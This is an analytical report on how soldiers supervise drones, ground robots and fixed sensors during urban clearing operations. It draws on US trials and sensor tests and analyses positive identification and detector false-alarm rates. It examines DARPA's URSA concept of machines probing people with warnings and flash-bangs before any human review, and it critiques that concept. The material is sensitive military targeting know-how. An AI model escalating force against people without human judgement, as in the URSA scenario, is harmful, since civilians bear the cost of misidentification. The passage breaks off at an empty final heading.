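# Human supervision of drones, ground robots and sensors in urban combat, and their part in decisions to use lethal force

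## Soldiers and machines in the clearing of a city block

A clearing operation is the search of buildings and streets to remove or capture enemy fighters. Infantry has long done this work on foot, one room at a time. Armies increasingly put machines ahead of the soldiers, such as small aircraft that survey the roofs, robots that carry a camera up a staircase, and unattended sensors in alleys. The military term is manned-unmanned teaming, which means soldiers and uncrewed machines carrying out one task together under human command. Most of these machines carry no weapon, but the information they send back can lead a person or another machine to open fire. The person who fires may never have seen the target directly.

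### Why the machines go first

Soldiers can often see a threat from far away in open country, but in a street their view ends at the next corner or the nearest curtain, and most shooting takes place across a few tens of metres. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *ATP 3-06/MCTP 12-10B* (2022), a joint manual on urban operations, distinguishes the outside of a city from its "internal space", meaning the unseen activity in and between buildings and in the cellars, sewers and tunnels below them. According to the manual, this space makes it harder to collect information and to control one's own troops, and it demands more combat power. In an ordinary apartment house, a fighter can use the front or back door, a window, the roof or a hole knocked through to the house next door to get behind soldiers who searched the ground floor ten minutes earlier.

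Civilians also go on living in a city during the fighting. Yates (2025), in *Combined Arms in Urban Operations*, notes that displaced civilians can greatly outnumber the troops there. He describes a US Army exercise in California in which the unit defending a mock town directed several dozen civilian role-players. The unit sent them out to protest just as the attackers tried to break in, and the attackers found they could not engage the defenders behind the crowd.

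A U.S. Marine Corps account of an experiment at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, describes room clearing as one of the most common and most dangerous tasks in urban warfare, which is why researchers there tried sending in a small robot. The first soldier through a door has to work out who is in the room while everyone inside can see him. If a robot goes in first, only the robot is exposed, and its operator, behind a wall, can in principle look for longer before anyone has to make a decision. This ought to help the residents as well as the soldiers.

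US Army leaders use the slogan "No blood for first contact" for the idea that robots should meet the enemy before soldiers do. Young and Winstead (2025) quote it in *Human-Machine Integration*, their account of the Army's first experimental robot platoon. In the trials, however, soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the robots ahead of them had met the enemy, and the ground robots could not operate far from the people controlling them.

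The idea has since spread beyond trials. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive around the town of Lyman in which ground robots scouted for the infantry, breached obstacles, carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. The operation covered a whole stretch of front, so it provides little evidence about fighting inside buildings. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a US Army trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026 that used drones and autonomous trucks to reduce soldiers' exposure while they breached obstacles. In October the Army ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems.

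### The machines and the people who run them

A drone here means an uncrewed aircraft of any size, armed or unarmed. A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle or legged machine that moves on the ground, armed or unarmed. An unattended ground sensor is a device that soldiers leave in place to report sound, vibration, heat or images without an operator beside it.

The word "operator" covers people who control these machines in quite different ways. One way is piloting, which means steering the machine continuously. In the Army's experimental platoon, as Young and Winstead describe it, soldiers drove the legged robots and the small throwable ones by remote control. Piloting takes a lot of people. The platoon's ground section had nine soldiers for three robots that could carry machine guns and two unarmed legged ones. It also had two small drones, which the legged robots' operators could fly only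 after putting those robots aside. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, complained to Military Times in 2020 that some of the new systems needed a dedicated human operator, when robots ought to free soldiers to make decisions in a fast battle.

A soldier can instead give a machine a task by naming a destination or an area to search, and the software works out the movement. *Robots Lighten the Load for Marines*, an undated article from the defence electronics association AFCEA, quotes Jeff Tomczak of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory on the lab's Expeditionary Modular Autonomous Vehicle, a ground robot that can carry cargo or weapons. Tomczak said a Marine could tell the robot where to go and did not have to watch or follow it. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, described trials in which squad members needed only a few taps on a handheld screen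 to act on what the machines had found or to change the search area.

Supervising means watching one or more machines carry out their tasks and stepping in when something goes wrong or a machine finds something. It takes fewer hours of attention than piloting, but the supervisor may know less about what is on the screen. A pilot knows what the camera has just passed because he pointed it there. A supervisor may first look at the picture when an alert appears, and must then judge the scene without having seen the minute before. One soldier can also switch between piloting, tasking and supervising several times in an afternoon, for example by taking the controls for a difficult staircase and releasing them in the corridor. An unattended sensor has no controls to take over, and the person who places it is not the one who reads its data.

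### From a detection to a shot

The targeting chain is the series of steps from detecting a possible target to assessing the result of an attack. A person or sensor detects movement, and someone works out what it is and where. A person with the authority to do so decides whether to attack and with what. A soldier, crew or machine carries out the attack, and someone then checks the result. Before the decision, a force's own rules normally require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the person or object is a lawful target. A corporal who meets an armed man in a hallway may go through the entire chain alone in two seconds. When a force sends machines ahead, it tends to divide the same steps among several people in different places, connected by radios and screens.

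With a human in the loop, a machine cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, whereas with a human on the loop, it can proceed unless a person watching it intervenes. Tomczak told AFCEA that everything his laboratory did with weapons had a "man in the loop". The Fort Bragg trial that Oliverio reports included a counter-drone turret whose weapon also needed a human to authorise it.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not describe the quality of a person's judgement. A soldier who approves every shot from a blurred picture, with three seconds to decide, is in the loop but may not be exercising meaningful human control. That contested standard requires people to make decisions to use force, with enough time, information and power to refuse. Both phrases also apply only to machines that can fire. When a drone is unarmed, a person makes every decision to shoot, but may know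 nothing about the target beyond what the drone's operator said over the radio.

### Who fires, and on whose information

In the simplest arrangement, a soldier fires using information from an unarmed machine. DARPA (2018) describes a trial in which autonomous robots with sensors detected enemy positions, and Marines then engaged them with a 40 mm grenade before the enemy could detect the Marines' movement. Young and Winstead describe how the operators of legged robots joined the squad entering a building and told it what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs.

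In other cases, soldiers use an unarmed machine, such as a drone, to find targets for a distant weapon. The operator reports a sighting, and someone with authority over mortars, artillery or a guided munition orders or refuses the attack. The people at the weapon usually cannot see the target.

In the remaining arrangement, the machine carries the weapon. Armed ground robots are already in combat. According to RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026), an uncrewed boat put a Ukrainian robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026, and the robot reportedly opened fire on Russian positions with a remotely operated gun. Public argument about military robots understandably concentrates on machines like this one, which raise their own questions of authority and control.

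Unarmed machines can still contribute to a decision to shoot. That decision rests on the beliefs that someone is there, that he has a weapon, that he is not a resident, and that nobody else is in the room, and a machine may supply any of them. If its report mistakes a crutch for a weapon, a rifleman who can see the target may notice the error, but a mortar crew has no chance to, and accurate fire then makes the outcome worse. Reports that nobody is present can also lead to deaths. For example, a robot's camera shows an empty hallway, a tired officer takes this to mean that the building is empty, and nobody accounts for the family on the third floor because the robot never climbed the stairs.

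### An invented block

Suppose a company of about a hundred soldiers is clearing a block with a four-storey apartment house on one side, a row of shops on the other and a courtyard between them. Most residents have left, but an unknown number remain. A drone circles overhead, and its operator sits with the company commander two streets back. A ground robot with a camera goes in ahead of the leading platoon, and a soldier near the platoon leader drives it. Two unattended sensors, left by a patrol the night before, cover the alley behind the apartment house and the entrance to its cellar. They detect sound and vibration and send alerts to a screen at the company command post. None of the four machines is armed.

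The platoon leader is at the scene and can send a squad through a door, hold it back, or let his soldiers fire at what they can see. The company commander cannot see the block directly, but he can request mortar fire on it.

In the early afternoon, the alley sensor sends an alert for what are probably footsteps moving towards the back door. A few minutes later, the drone's camera shows two figures on the roof, one holding something long. The ground robot on the first-floor landing sends a picture of a half-open door. All of this information is accurate, but it doesn't establish that the people on the roof are the people from the alley, that they are fighters, or that the flat behind the door is empty.

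A drone operator reports "two men on the roof, one armed". If the platoon leader passes this on and his soldiers fire at the next silhouette above the parapet, they have acted on information from an unarmed drone. If the company commander responds to the report by requesting mortars, the same drone has cued a distant weapon. The camera recorded a long object, which the operator interpreted as a weapon, but neither the platoon leader nor the commander can tell that from the report.

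### The Muscatatuck assessment, November 2018

The US Marine Corps tested a company much like this one from 5 to 15 November 2018. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory ran the test, which it called a limited operational assessment, at Muscatatuck Urban Training Center in Indiana. According to *Human-robot teams take on urban terrains in Indiana-based training* (Strode, 2018), the purpose was to investigate how effective a Marine infantry company would be in combat with air and ground robots and the communications and command equipment to support them. The Army's Maneuver Battle Lab evaluated the software that the Marines used to fly several drones as a swarm.

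The fullest public description of the design is a photograph caption, *MCWL seeks to enhance the future force with Manned and Unmanned Teaming* (Lyman, 2019). It describes twenty-five events in which Marines of Echo Company, 2nd Battalion, 6th Marine Regiment, took part in controlled scenarios of platoon and company size. The hoped-for gains it lists are better situational awareness, greater lethality, improved survivability and easier supply. The list does not include fewer mistaken engagements or less harm to civilians. The equipment included an armed version of the ground vehicle that Tomczak described. Marines used a common controller to manage the vehicle's autonomous movement and operate its heavy machine gun.

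Strode's article describes one sighting from start to finish. A lance corporal operating the swarm said it had identified "two hostiles on a roof top", which he and his colleagues reported to the radio operator in the company's intelligence cell. The platoon commander then authorised a call for fire with a Switchblade, a small munition that flies to its target like a drone, and the lance corporal said it took out the threat. Another Marine recalled that the enemy on the roof had seen the drones coming and tried to hide, and was out of action forty-five seconds later.

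The scenario for this exercise placed opponents on the roof, but in real combat a resident might also try to hide from a group of approaching drones. In the exercise, an unarmed machine cued a separate weapon, and the platoon commander gave permission. If the forty-five seconds run from the attempt to hide to the strike, they include the radio call, the commander's decision and the munition's flight. Strode does not record what the commander saw, whether he asked anything, or whether he had ever refused a request.

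The company commander, Captain Shane Halpern, said the aircraft provided good information, but that the company was more effective with its own precision weapons to exploit it. He wanted something like an armed quadcopter that could attack a target immediately. Moving the weapon closer to the sensor in this way would shorten the chain from detection to attack, but it would also remove some of the points at which someone might object.

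The Marine Corps does not appear to have published formal findings from the evaluation. The public record consists of participants' remarks, mostly enthusiastic, in an article by a member of one of the two laboratories that ran it. The record contains no comparison with a company that had no robots, no count of missed or mistaken identifications and no measure of how busy the operators were. Brigadier General Christian Wortman, who commanded the Warfighting Laboratory, told Defense Daily (2018) that the Marines were only starting to tap the potential of such systems, and that the wider programme would end with a large urban experiment in summer 2019.

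Controlled scenarios are also limited because the opponent does roughly what the script requires. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has run at least one urban experiment as free play, with US Marines and British Royal Marines opposing each other. In *Using Virtual Environments to assess Human-Robot Teams during MAGTF Operations*, a summary for the same laboratory, Brutzman and Fitzpatrick (2019) called extensive field testing "often unfeasible and always costly" and proposed simulation as an alternative. They also expected success to depend on how well people led the mixed teams, which the public accounts of Muscatatuck describe least.

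Tomczak told AFCEA that in field tests, Marines who should have been looking for the enemy were going "heads down into the tablet" that controlled the robot. He compared it to using a cellphone while driving. He did not tie this observation to Muscatatuck.

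## What drones, ground robots and fixed sensors can detect in a city

A Marine using a tablet depends on what the robot's sensors can detect and how much of that data the radio can transmit out of the building. The public accounts of Muscatatuck contain no measurements of either, but other teams have tested similar machines in mock towns, warehouses and stairwells.

### Detection, recognition and identification

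Detection means establishing that something is there. Recognition means telling what kind of thing it is, for example a person or a curtain moving in the wind. Identification means establishing who the person is, or exactly what the object is. In the invented block, the alley sensor detected movement, and the drone's camera let its operator recognise two people, but no machine identified anyone. Positive identification also requires judging whether the person is a lawful target, which even a sharp photograph of a face may not settle.

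Engineers have long used a rule of thumb, the Johnson criteria, to relate these levels to the sharpness of a picture. They count how many pairs of dark and light stripes a camera could separate across the narrowest side of an object. For an even chance of detecting the object, an observer needs about one pair. Recognising it takes four, and identifying it, for example by naming the model of a vehicle, takes between six and seven. A man facing the camera is about half a metre wide, so to recognise him an observer needs a picture that separates stripe pairs about 12 cm wide. An object in his hands may be only 5 cm wide, and recognising it requires pairs little more than 1 cm wide, so a picture can easily show a man but be far too coarse to show what he is holding.

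### Drones outside the building

A small drone usually sends its operator live video from a daylight camera, and many can also carry a thermal camera. *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports more than 100 tests of eight such drones. The University of Massachusetts Lowell ran the tests for the US Army, mostly in 2023, using nine methods meant for dense urban areas. These covered radio links, navigation, wind, confined flight, mapping and what the camera could show.

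The team measured the cameras using targets with five nested rings, each with a gap, as on an optician's chart. The operator had to say which way each gap pointed. The gaps were between 20 mm and 0.5 mm wide, and the smallest one the operator read correctly gave the finest detail visible on the screen. In one test, the team put 35 targets on and around a two-storey cluster of shipping containers, including a few visible only through doors and windows. Four drones inspected the cluster from outside.

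| Drone | Time taken | Targets inspected | Average finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumenier Nighthawk V3 | 11 min | 100% | 19.3 mm |
| Parrot ANAFI USA GOV | 18 min | 100% | 1.9 mm |
| Teal Golden Eagle | 18 min | 91% | 7.5 mm |
| Skydio X2D | 20 min | 100% | 2.8 mm |

The Nighthawk's operator finished well ahead of the others and inspected every target, but could rarely read anything except the largest ring. A 20 mm gap corresponds to a stripe pair of 40 mm, which is fine enough to recognise a man but about three times too coarse to recognise the object in his hands. The ANAFI's picture would be sharp enough for both. Each operator could truthfully report having covered the whole building, and a commander who heard only that would not know how much detail the operator had been able to see.

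These figures are probably close to the best a supervisor could hope for, because the rings did not move, the operators knew what they were looking for, and nobody was trying to bring the drone down. The team did not test whether an operator would notice a person in a dark window.

To test the radio links, the team flew five drones away from their operators over low hills at Fort Devens in Massachusetts, checking control, video and a ring target every 100 m. Three drones reached the end of the 1,200 m range, and the other two lost contact after 600 m and 700 m. The handbook also sets out a 200 m version of the test among buildings, but the published distances come from the hills and are a poor guide to radio range in a street.

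Three drones then flew back to the start automatically and, using satellite positioning, landed within 2 m of it. When the Skydio navigated by camera alone, it landed 41 m away. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so the second figure may be more relevant in a city. With an error that large, an operator who correctly reports a man at a window could still send soldiers to the wrong house. Norton and colleagues also compared maps made from drone photographs and video with surveyed markers. The average error in the flat maps was usually about a metre, enough to put a sighting on the wrong side of a party wall.

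Seven drones also attempted three circuits through passages 1 m, 2 m and 3 m wide. Four completed every pass, two of them without touching a wall. One of the others, the Cleo Robotics Dronut, had radio problems, so its operator had to stand 3 m away. The operators of the rest were 110 m away.

A drone can save its battery by landing on a ledge and watching from there, but it may see much less than it would in flight. With the drone perched 3 m up, the ANAFI's operator could inspect every target along the ground, while the Skydio's operator could inspect none because the Skydio's camera cannot turn after landing.

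### Drones inside the building

Walls and floors weaken the radio signal as well as blocking the view. Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report*, tested the same eight drone models indoors. At Lowell, the seven that the team could fly safely worked through two to five walls, most of them plasterboard, but five of the seven could not work through more than one concrete floor. In steel-container buildings at Muscatatuck, one drone lost contact behind the first wall, while others still worked behind four. An operator in the street may therefore get a good picture from a drone on the ground floor of an apartment building and none from a drone on the third.

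Video can also arrive late. The Skydio's video was 0.18 seconds behind events through four walls, but almost eight seconds behind once a concrete wall was added. A late picture can look like a live one, and in eight seconds a person can leave a room or put down whatever he was carrying. Radio interference can also make the operator lose control of the aircraft. When the team deliberately interfered with the signal of a hovering Vantage Vesper, the drone kept climbing, veered from side to side, hit a wall and broke up.

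Many small drones hold their position indoors by tracking features in camera images, so darkness affects their flight as well as the picture. Of four models tested that take off from the ground, two took off in the dark in all five attempts, one did once and one never did. Thermal cameras work without light and often through thin smoke, but ordinary window glass blocks the heat radiation they detect, and neither they nor visible-light cameras can see through a brick wall.

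The operator may also see less than the camera records. When Norton and colleagues tested the Flyability Elios 2 in a room with the ring targets, the operator could make out details as small as 5.5 mm on average during the flight. Examining the footage afterwards revealed details as small as 2.8 mm, but by then the decision to enter or fire might already have been made.

### Flying without a radio or satellite link

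Where the radio link is weak, a drone can be built to fly without one. DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme, which ran from 2015 to 2018, developed software to let small drones fly through unfamiliar places without a pilot, satellite positioning or a link to the operator. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes the programme's flights in a mock town in Georgia. A drone from the University of Pennsylvania flew through a second-storey window with inches to spare, looked for open rooms along a hallway, went down a stairwell and left by a door. Another, from MIT and Draper Laboratory, recognised parked cars and marked them on a map, with pictures that a soldier could open on a handheld device.

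DARPA did not say how many attempts these flights took or how many failed. The published success rates come from the programme's first phase, which had no urban site. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) reviews that phase but not the second, in which each team worked to its own strengths and the results were not comparable.

In the first phase, three teams fitted their own sensors and software to a common drone and sent it to find a goal, such as a red vehicle, from a compass bearing, a distance and a satellite image. A run succeeded if the drone came within about 12 m of the target. In a warehouse course in April 2016, 71 of 120 runs succeeded. That November, drones flew outdoors among trees and a few structures. They reached the goal in 39 of 136 runs and returned to the start in 19. The last experiment, in May 2017, combined rough ground, an open tarmac and a dim warehouse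 interior. Drones reached the goal in 49 of 303 runs and returned in 23. Norton and Yanco linked the difficulty to the variety of environments, which was wider than in any earlier experiment. The tasks also included sharper changes between bright sun and dim indoor light.

These results are nine years old, and camera navigation has since become standard on small drones, so the 8 per cent success rate is not a guide to current machines. But a supervisor still sees nothing from a drone flying without a link until it returns or comes back into radio range. If it never returns, the supervisor cannot tell whether it hit a door frame or somebody inside knocked it down.

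### Ground robots

A ground robot can wait in a hallway for much longer than a drone can hover, and it can carry heavier sensors. *Semi-autonomous UAV/UGV for dismounted urban operations* (Trentini and Beckman, 2010), a Canadian defence research concept, lists surveillance equipment and detectors for chemical, biological and radioactive hazards among the possible loads. But a small robot's camera is usually close to the floor, so it may show what is under a bed and miss a person lying on top. Rubble and closed doors can stop the robot or leave it pointing at a wall.

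In September 2010, the US Army tested a small tracked robot with an infantry battalion at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in three 96-hour scenarios. The robot, a small drone and two kinds of ground sensor were part of a programme to modernise the Army's infantry brigades. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged the robot the only one of these systems ready for combat. The soldiers had used it successfully on a range of missions.

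The robot's radio needed a clear line of sight to the operator, and after two years of tests DOT&E still wanted a longer range. DOT&E also suggested a tether, which would let soldiers work the robot from farther away and pull it back out of a confined space. The soldiers controlling the robot set up the equipment for sending pictures over the network in only 4 of 35 taskings, and sent a single image in the whole test. Everyone else had to rely on the operator's description.

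According to DOT&E, software compressed the images from the programme's drone so that the network could carry them, which reduced their quality. An officer farther up the chain might therefore recognise less in an image than the operator had.

### Sensors left in place

Unattended ground sensors can pick up sound, vibration, heat, images and changes in a magnetic field, such as those caused by a passing vehicle. The best-known military network of such sensors was Igloo White, which the United States ran in Laos from the late 1960s to the early 1970s. Aircraft dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand. Analysts there used the order in which the sensors responded to estimate a convoy's direction and speed, then directed bombers to it.

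The analysts inferred that lorries were present without seeing them. On a military supply road in the forest, the sound of an engine at night was a fair sign of a lorry. The same reasoning works badly in an inhabited city, where a vibration sensor outside an apartment house may give the same alert for a fighter, a resident fetching water or the army's own patrol.

The US Army's brigade programme included a sensor made for cities, a small camera and intrusion detector similar to a commercial burglar alarm, which soldiers would leave in a building or tunnel after searching it. In the first operational test, at Fort Bliss in Texas in 2009, the urban sensors and a larger model for open ground connected poorly, had too short a range, produced poor images and often failed, according to *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Increment 1 Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)*.

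The manufacturer then fitted a sharper camera and made other improvements. In the 2010 test at White Sands, the urban sensors ran for an average of 157 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 105. However, DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)* found that the sensors gave soldiers little useful intelligence and that their images were often "dark, blurry, and unusable". Meeting the reliability target evidently did not ensure that soldiers could recognise what had set off a sensor. The sensors were also heavy, hard to hide and could not transmit without a clear line of sight. In February 2011 the Pentagon cancelled both kinds of ground sensor and the small drone but continued to buy the robot.

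Cameras and batteries have improved since then, so the blurred pictures may no longer be typical. The transmission problem is harder to dismiss, because several of the drones at Lowell had much newer radios and still lost contact once one concrete floor was in the way. A sensor in a cellar also cannot move to find a better signal.

### Why an empty screen does not show an empty room

The indoor tests at Lowell included an unfurnished room with ring targets on the walls, floor and ceiling. The operator worked from outside with his back to the doorway. Four of the seven drones covered all the targets. The other three covered 83 to 96 per cent, mainly because their cameras could not tilt far enough. Without zoom, the operators took about three and a half to six and a half minutes to inspect the room. A faster method with the Skydio, using a single all-round view, took 24 seconds but resolved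 details down to only 19 mm.

People in a real flat can move, and wardrobes, beds and a bathroom door give them places to hide. Six of the seven drones that Norton and colleagues measured for noise produced at least 80 decibels at 2.5 m, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. A fighter or a frightened family would hear one coming and could hide.

A search that finds nobody can still leave considerable doubt. Suppose that people are living in 300 of 1,000 flats, and that a drone's sweep detects somebody in three out of four of the occupied ones. The sweeps will find nobody in 775 flats, of which 700 are empty and 75 are occupied, so about one "empty" flat in ten has someone inside. If the operator sees nobody in any of the ten flats in a house, the chance that at least one is occupied is still about 64 per cent, assuming that each flat's occupancy is independent of the others. These figures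 are invented, but the chance of missing someone always grows with the number of rooms. An officer who hears "nobody seen" ten times may grow more certain that the house is empty, but he should be less certain of that than he is that any one flat is empty.

A display of what the machine has not seen would help the operator. The drones in DARPA's mock town already built maps as they flew, and one recorded where it had been. Software that also tracked the camera's direction could colour in each surface the camera had viewed closely enough to recognise a person, and leave everything else blank. The inside of a closed wardrobe and the far side of a bed would stay blank. The display could also show when each area was last viewed, since a room that was empty twenty minutes ago may not be empty now.

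The display should have a separate mark for lost signals. A video screen should make it obvious when the picture has frozen or fallen several seconds behind. A fixed sensor can send a short status message every few minutes, so that the person at the command post can tell whether the alley is quiet or the sensor's battery is dead. The display also depends on accurate position data. If a drone's reported position is off by 41 m, the display will colour in the wrong house.

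## Telling a fighter from a civilian

Suppose a drone's live video shows two adults on the roof of the right apartment house, one of them holding something long. The operator still has to work out whether they are fighters, and in many cities fighters dress like civilians.

### The evidence for positive identification

Soldiers usually base a positive identification on several kinds of evidence. A uniform is the simplest, but fighters can take theirs off, and police officers and ambulance crews wear uniforms too. A weapon is strong evidence if the observer is sure that it is one, although guards and householders may also keep guns. Conduct can be stronger evidence than either, as when a man fires at soldiers from a window, but it can also be ambiguous. A man on a roof with a phone may be directing mortar fire or trying to get a signal.

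A person's location is limited evidence of whether they are a fighter. Someone running out of a building a minute after shots were fired from it may be the shooter or a resident fleeing the shooter. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined city in which a river separates a demilitarised zone from friendly territory. A software assistant alerts the operator that a hostile convoy has passed certain coordinates and now counts as a valid target. Software can easily check whether a vehicle has crossed a line, but someone must already have established that the convoy was hostile. A drone in the same scenario also detects wounded soldiers, whom the law protects if their wounds have taken them out of the fight.

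Intelligence, such as an intercepted call or an informant's tip, can link a particular person to an armed group, but a soldier in the street usually cannot check it. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, warns that weak analysis can lead a force to misjudge how confident it should be in an identification. The article also distinguishes civilian deaths that result from misidentifying the target from those that occur because nobody noticed civilians nearby. In the second case, an operator might correctly identify a fighter on a roof without knowing that a family is in the flat below.

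A long object in a man's hands could be a rifle, a pipe, a camera tripod or an aerial that a resident is trying to fix, and his arm or a parapet may hide the part that would identify it. Running across a street is just as ambiguous, since a fighter may be trying to reach a firing position and a resident may be fleeing gunfire. Such evidence helps identify a fighter only to the extent that it is more common among fighters than civilians. If nine in ten people in each group run when shooting starts, seeing a man run doesn't help the observer tell which group he belongs to.

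### Status and conduct

Under international law, members of an enemy's armed forces are lawful targets because of their status. They may be attacked even when asleep or unarmed, until they surrender, are captured or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces part of a card on opening fire from the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003. In one example, an unarmed enemy soldier sees an American and only stares. The correct response on the card is to shoot, because the man belongs to a hostile force. The example assumes he is known to be an enemy soldier, but nobody knows whether the people on the invented block are.

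When fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to infer a person's status from their conduct, and the two can become hard to distinguish. A platoon might take a man for a fighter because he was on a roof with a long object, and still treat him as one after he has put it down and gone inside, even though he may have been a civilian holding a pipe.

A label on a screen can hide how little evidence there is for judging someone a fighter or a civilian. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) makes the legal point that targeting must rest on facts about a person's function and conduct at the time of the attack, and that calling him a terrorist does not supply those facts. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes an early image classifier that used this label. The software drew a red box around any person with a gun in the robot's camera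 feed and displayed the probability that he was a terrorist. It classified anyone without a gun as a civilian. At best, the percentage estimated the probability that the person had a gun, so the software would give an armed police officer a high score and classify an unarmed enemy commander as a civilian.

Some doubt often remains about whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, such doubt does not always rule out an attack under US rules, so it matters how much is left after a machine has flagged someone.

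### Four fighters among 200 adults

Suppose 200 adults are on and around the invented block, and four of them are fighters. A detector, meaning here any software that marks people as possible fighters, flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians. On average it flags 3.6 of the four fighters and 9.8 of the 196 civilians, so only about 27 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

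The same result follows from the odds. Before the detector flags anyone, the odds that a given adult is a fighter are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, because 90 divided by 5 is 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 49, a probability of about 27 per cent. The flag makes it much more likely that the person is a fighter, but he is still probably a civilian.

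A manufacturer could truthfully describe this detector as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 190 of the 200 adults correctly. But a detector that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate. The detector is far more reliable when it clears someone than when it flags someone. Of the 187 or so adults it leaves unflagged, on average 0.4 are fighters, or about one in 470.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many civilians are present. If all but 16 of the civilians leave and the four fighters stay, the same detector flags 3.6 fighters and 0.8 civilians, so about 82 per cent of its flags are correct. A commander who learned to trust the detector in a nearly empty district would therefore be wrong to trust the same detector as much on a crowded block.

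A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, meaning that it is no more likely to flag a civilian whom the first has wrongly flagged than any other civilian. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, both detectors will flag 3.24 fighters and 0.49 civilians on average, so about 87 per cent of the people whom both flag are fighters. However, a commander who waits for both detectors to flag someone will miss 0.76 fighters on average, compared with 0.4 with one detector.

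| People whom the commander counts as flagged | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the first detector flags | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Anyone both flag, with independent errors | 3.24 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Anyone both flag, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 3.24 | 4.9 | 40% |
| Anyone both flag, if the second always repeats the first | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |

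Errors by different machines are often related. Two drones with their cameras pointed at the same pipe may both mistake it for a rifle because they run the same software, trained on the same pictures. A person can also repeat a machine's error. If a drone operator hears "possible weapon" before he looks at the picture, his agreement is weaker evidence than if he had looked first.

Sources that work differently are more likely to produce different errors. The vibration sensor in the alley, for example, cannot mistake a pipe for a rifle, and a resident who phones to report two strangers going up to the roof may know nothing about either machine. However, the sensor's alert is evidence about the men on the roof only if they set it off and fighters are more likely than residents to use the alley.

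### Test images and a populated street

The 5 per cent in this example is invented, and a real detector's rate depends on the pictures used to test it. If they show only soldiers with rifles and pedestrians with empty hands, the test can't measure how often the software makes its most dangerous mistake, which is to take an object a civilian is carrying for a weapon. A test that resembled a populated city would include people carrying crutches, umbrellas, brooms and building materials. It would show them from above, partly hidden by balconies or washing lines, at dusk and in smoke, in video compressed for the radio link. If the detector flags 10 per cent of the civilians on the block instead of 5, the share of correct flags falls from 27 per cent to about 16.

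A test's error rate also depends on whether it counts errors per picture or per person. A drone may take many pictures of the same resident in an afternoon. If each picture had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty pictures would be about 79 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower because the errors would not be independent, but a commander still cannot treat a rate per picture as a rate per person.

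### DARPA's attempt to test intent

In October 2020, DARPA invited research on urban surveillance, as Martin (2020) reported in *DARPA to Seek Studies for Simplified Urban Operations*. In its call, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA explained that threats were too rare and the inference too complex for software to pick them out just by watching people. That left human judgement as the most reliable method, despite its biases and imperfect memory. DARPA wanted a library of actions a robot could take towards people to help tell threats from others without raising tensions.

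The research was to use a test environment from an older programme, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). According to DARPA's *URSA*, the programme aimed to develop autonomous systems that would, under soldiers' supervision, detect hostile forces and positively identify them before US troops came into contact with them. Humans would still decide whether to escalate. The machines would deliver a message or some other stimulus, which the researchers called a probe, and record how the person responded, rather than rely on passive observation.

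In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed URSA, compared this with a military checkpoint. A van approaches at 55 miles an hour, and soldiers have 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare, and learn a little more from each response by the driver. Root said that a driver who drove past several signs still might not be a target, but at some point would have "failed a number of tests".

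GCN (2018), a government technology publication, relayed DARPA's own example of how the system might work:

1. A fixed sensor detects a person crossing a junction towards a military installation, away from the usual footpaths. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning, and the person runs into a building.
2. Someone comes out of a different door at the far end. The system matches him to the person who went in and sends another drone, which finds that he is again moving towards a restricted area.
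3. The drone sets off a non-lethal flash-bang device at a safe distance to get his attention and delivers a sterner warning.
4. A third drone flies in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him, but his gait and direction do not change. The system then alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it has observed and done.

Each of these responses can have an innocent explanation, even if together they look suspicious. Running indoors is a sensible response to a warning. The person who leaves by the other door may live at that end of the building, or may be a different person whose movements the software has joined to the first person's. A man who keeps walking may be deaf, in shock or unable to understand the language. The responses are also not independent. A man who cannot hear the first warning will not hear the second, so ignoring both is little more suspicious than ignoring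 one.

Root told FCW that autonomous machines would never do this on their own. GCN's account of the example includes no human decision before the final alert, and by then the machines have already set off a flash-bang near someone who may be a resident. Even if a human makes the final judgement, the machines have already influenced both the behaviour being judged and the record the human must rely on.

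### Advisers, companies and the second phase

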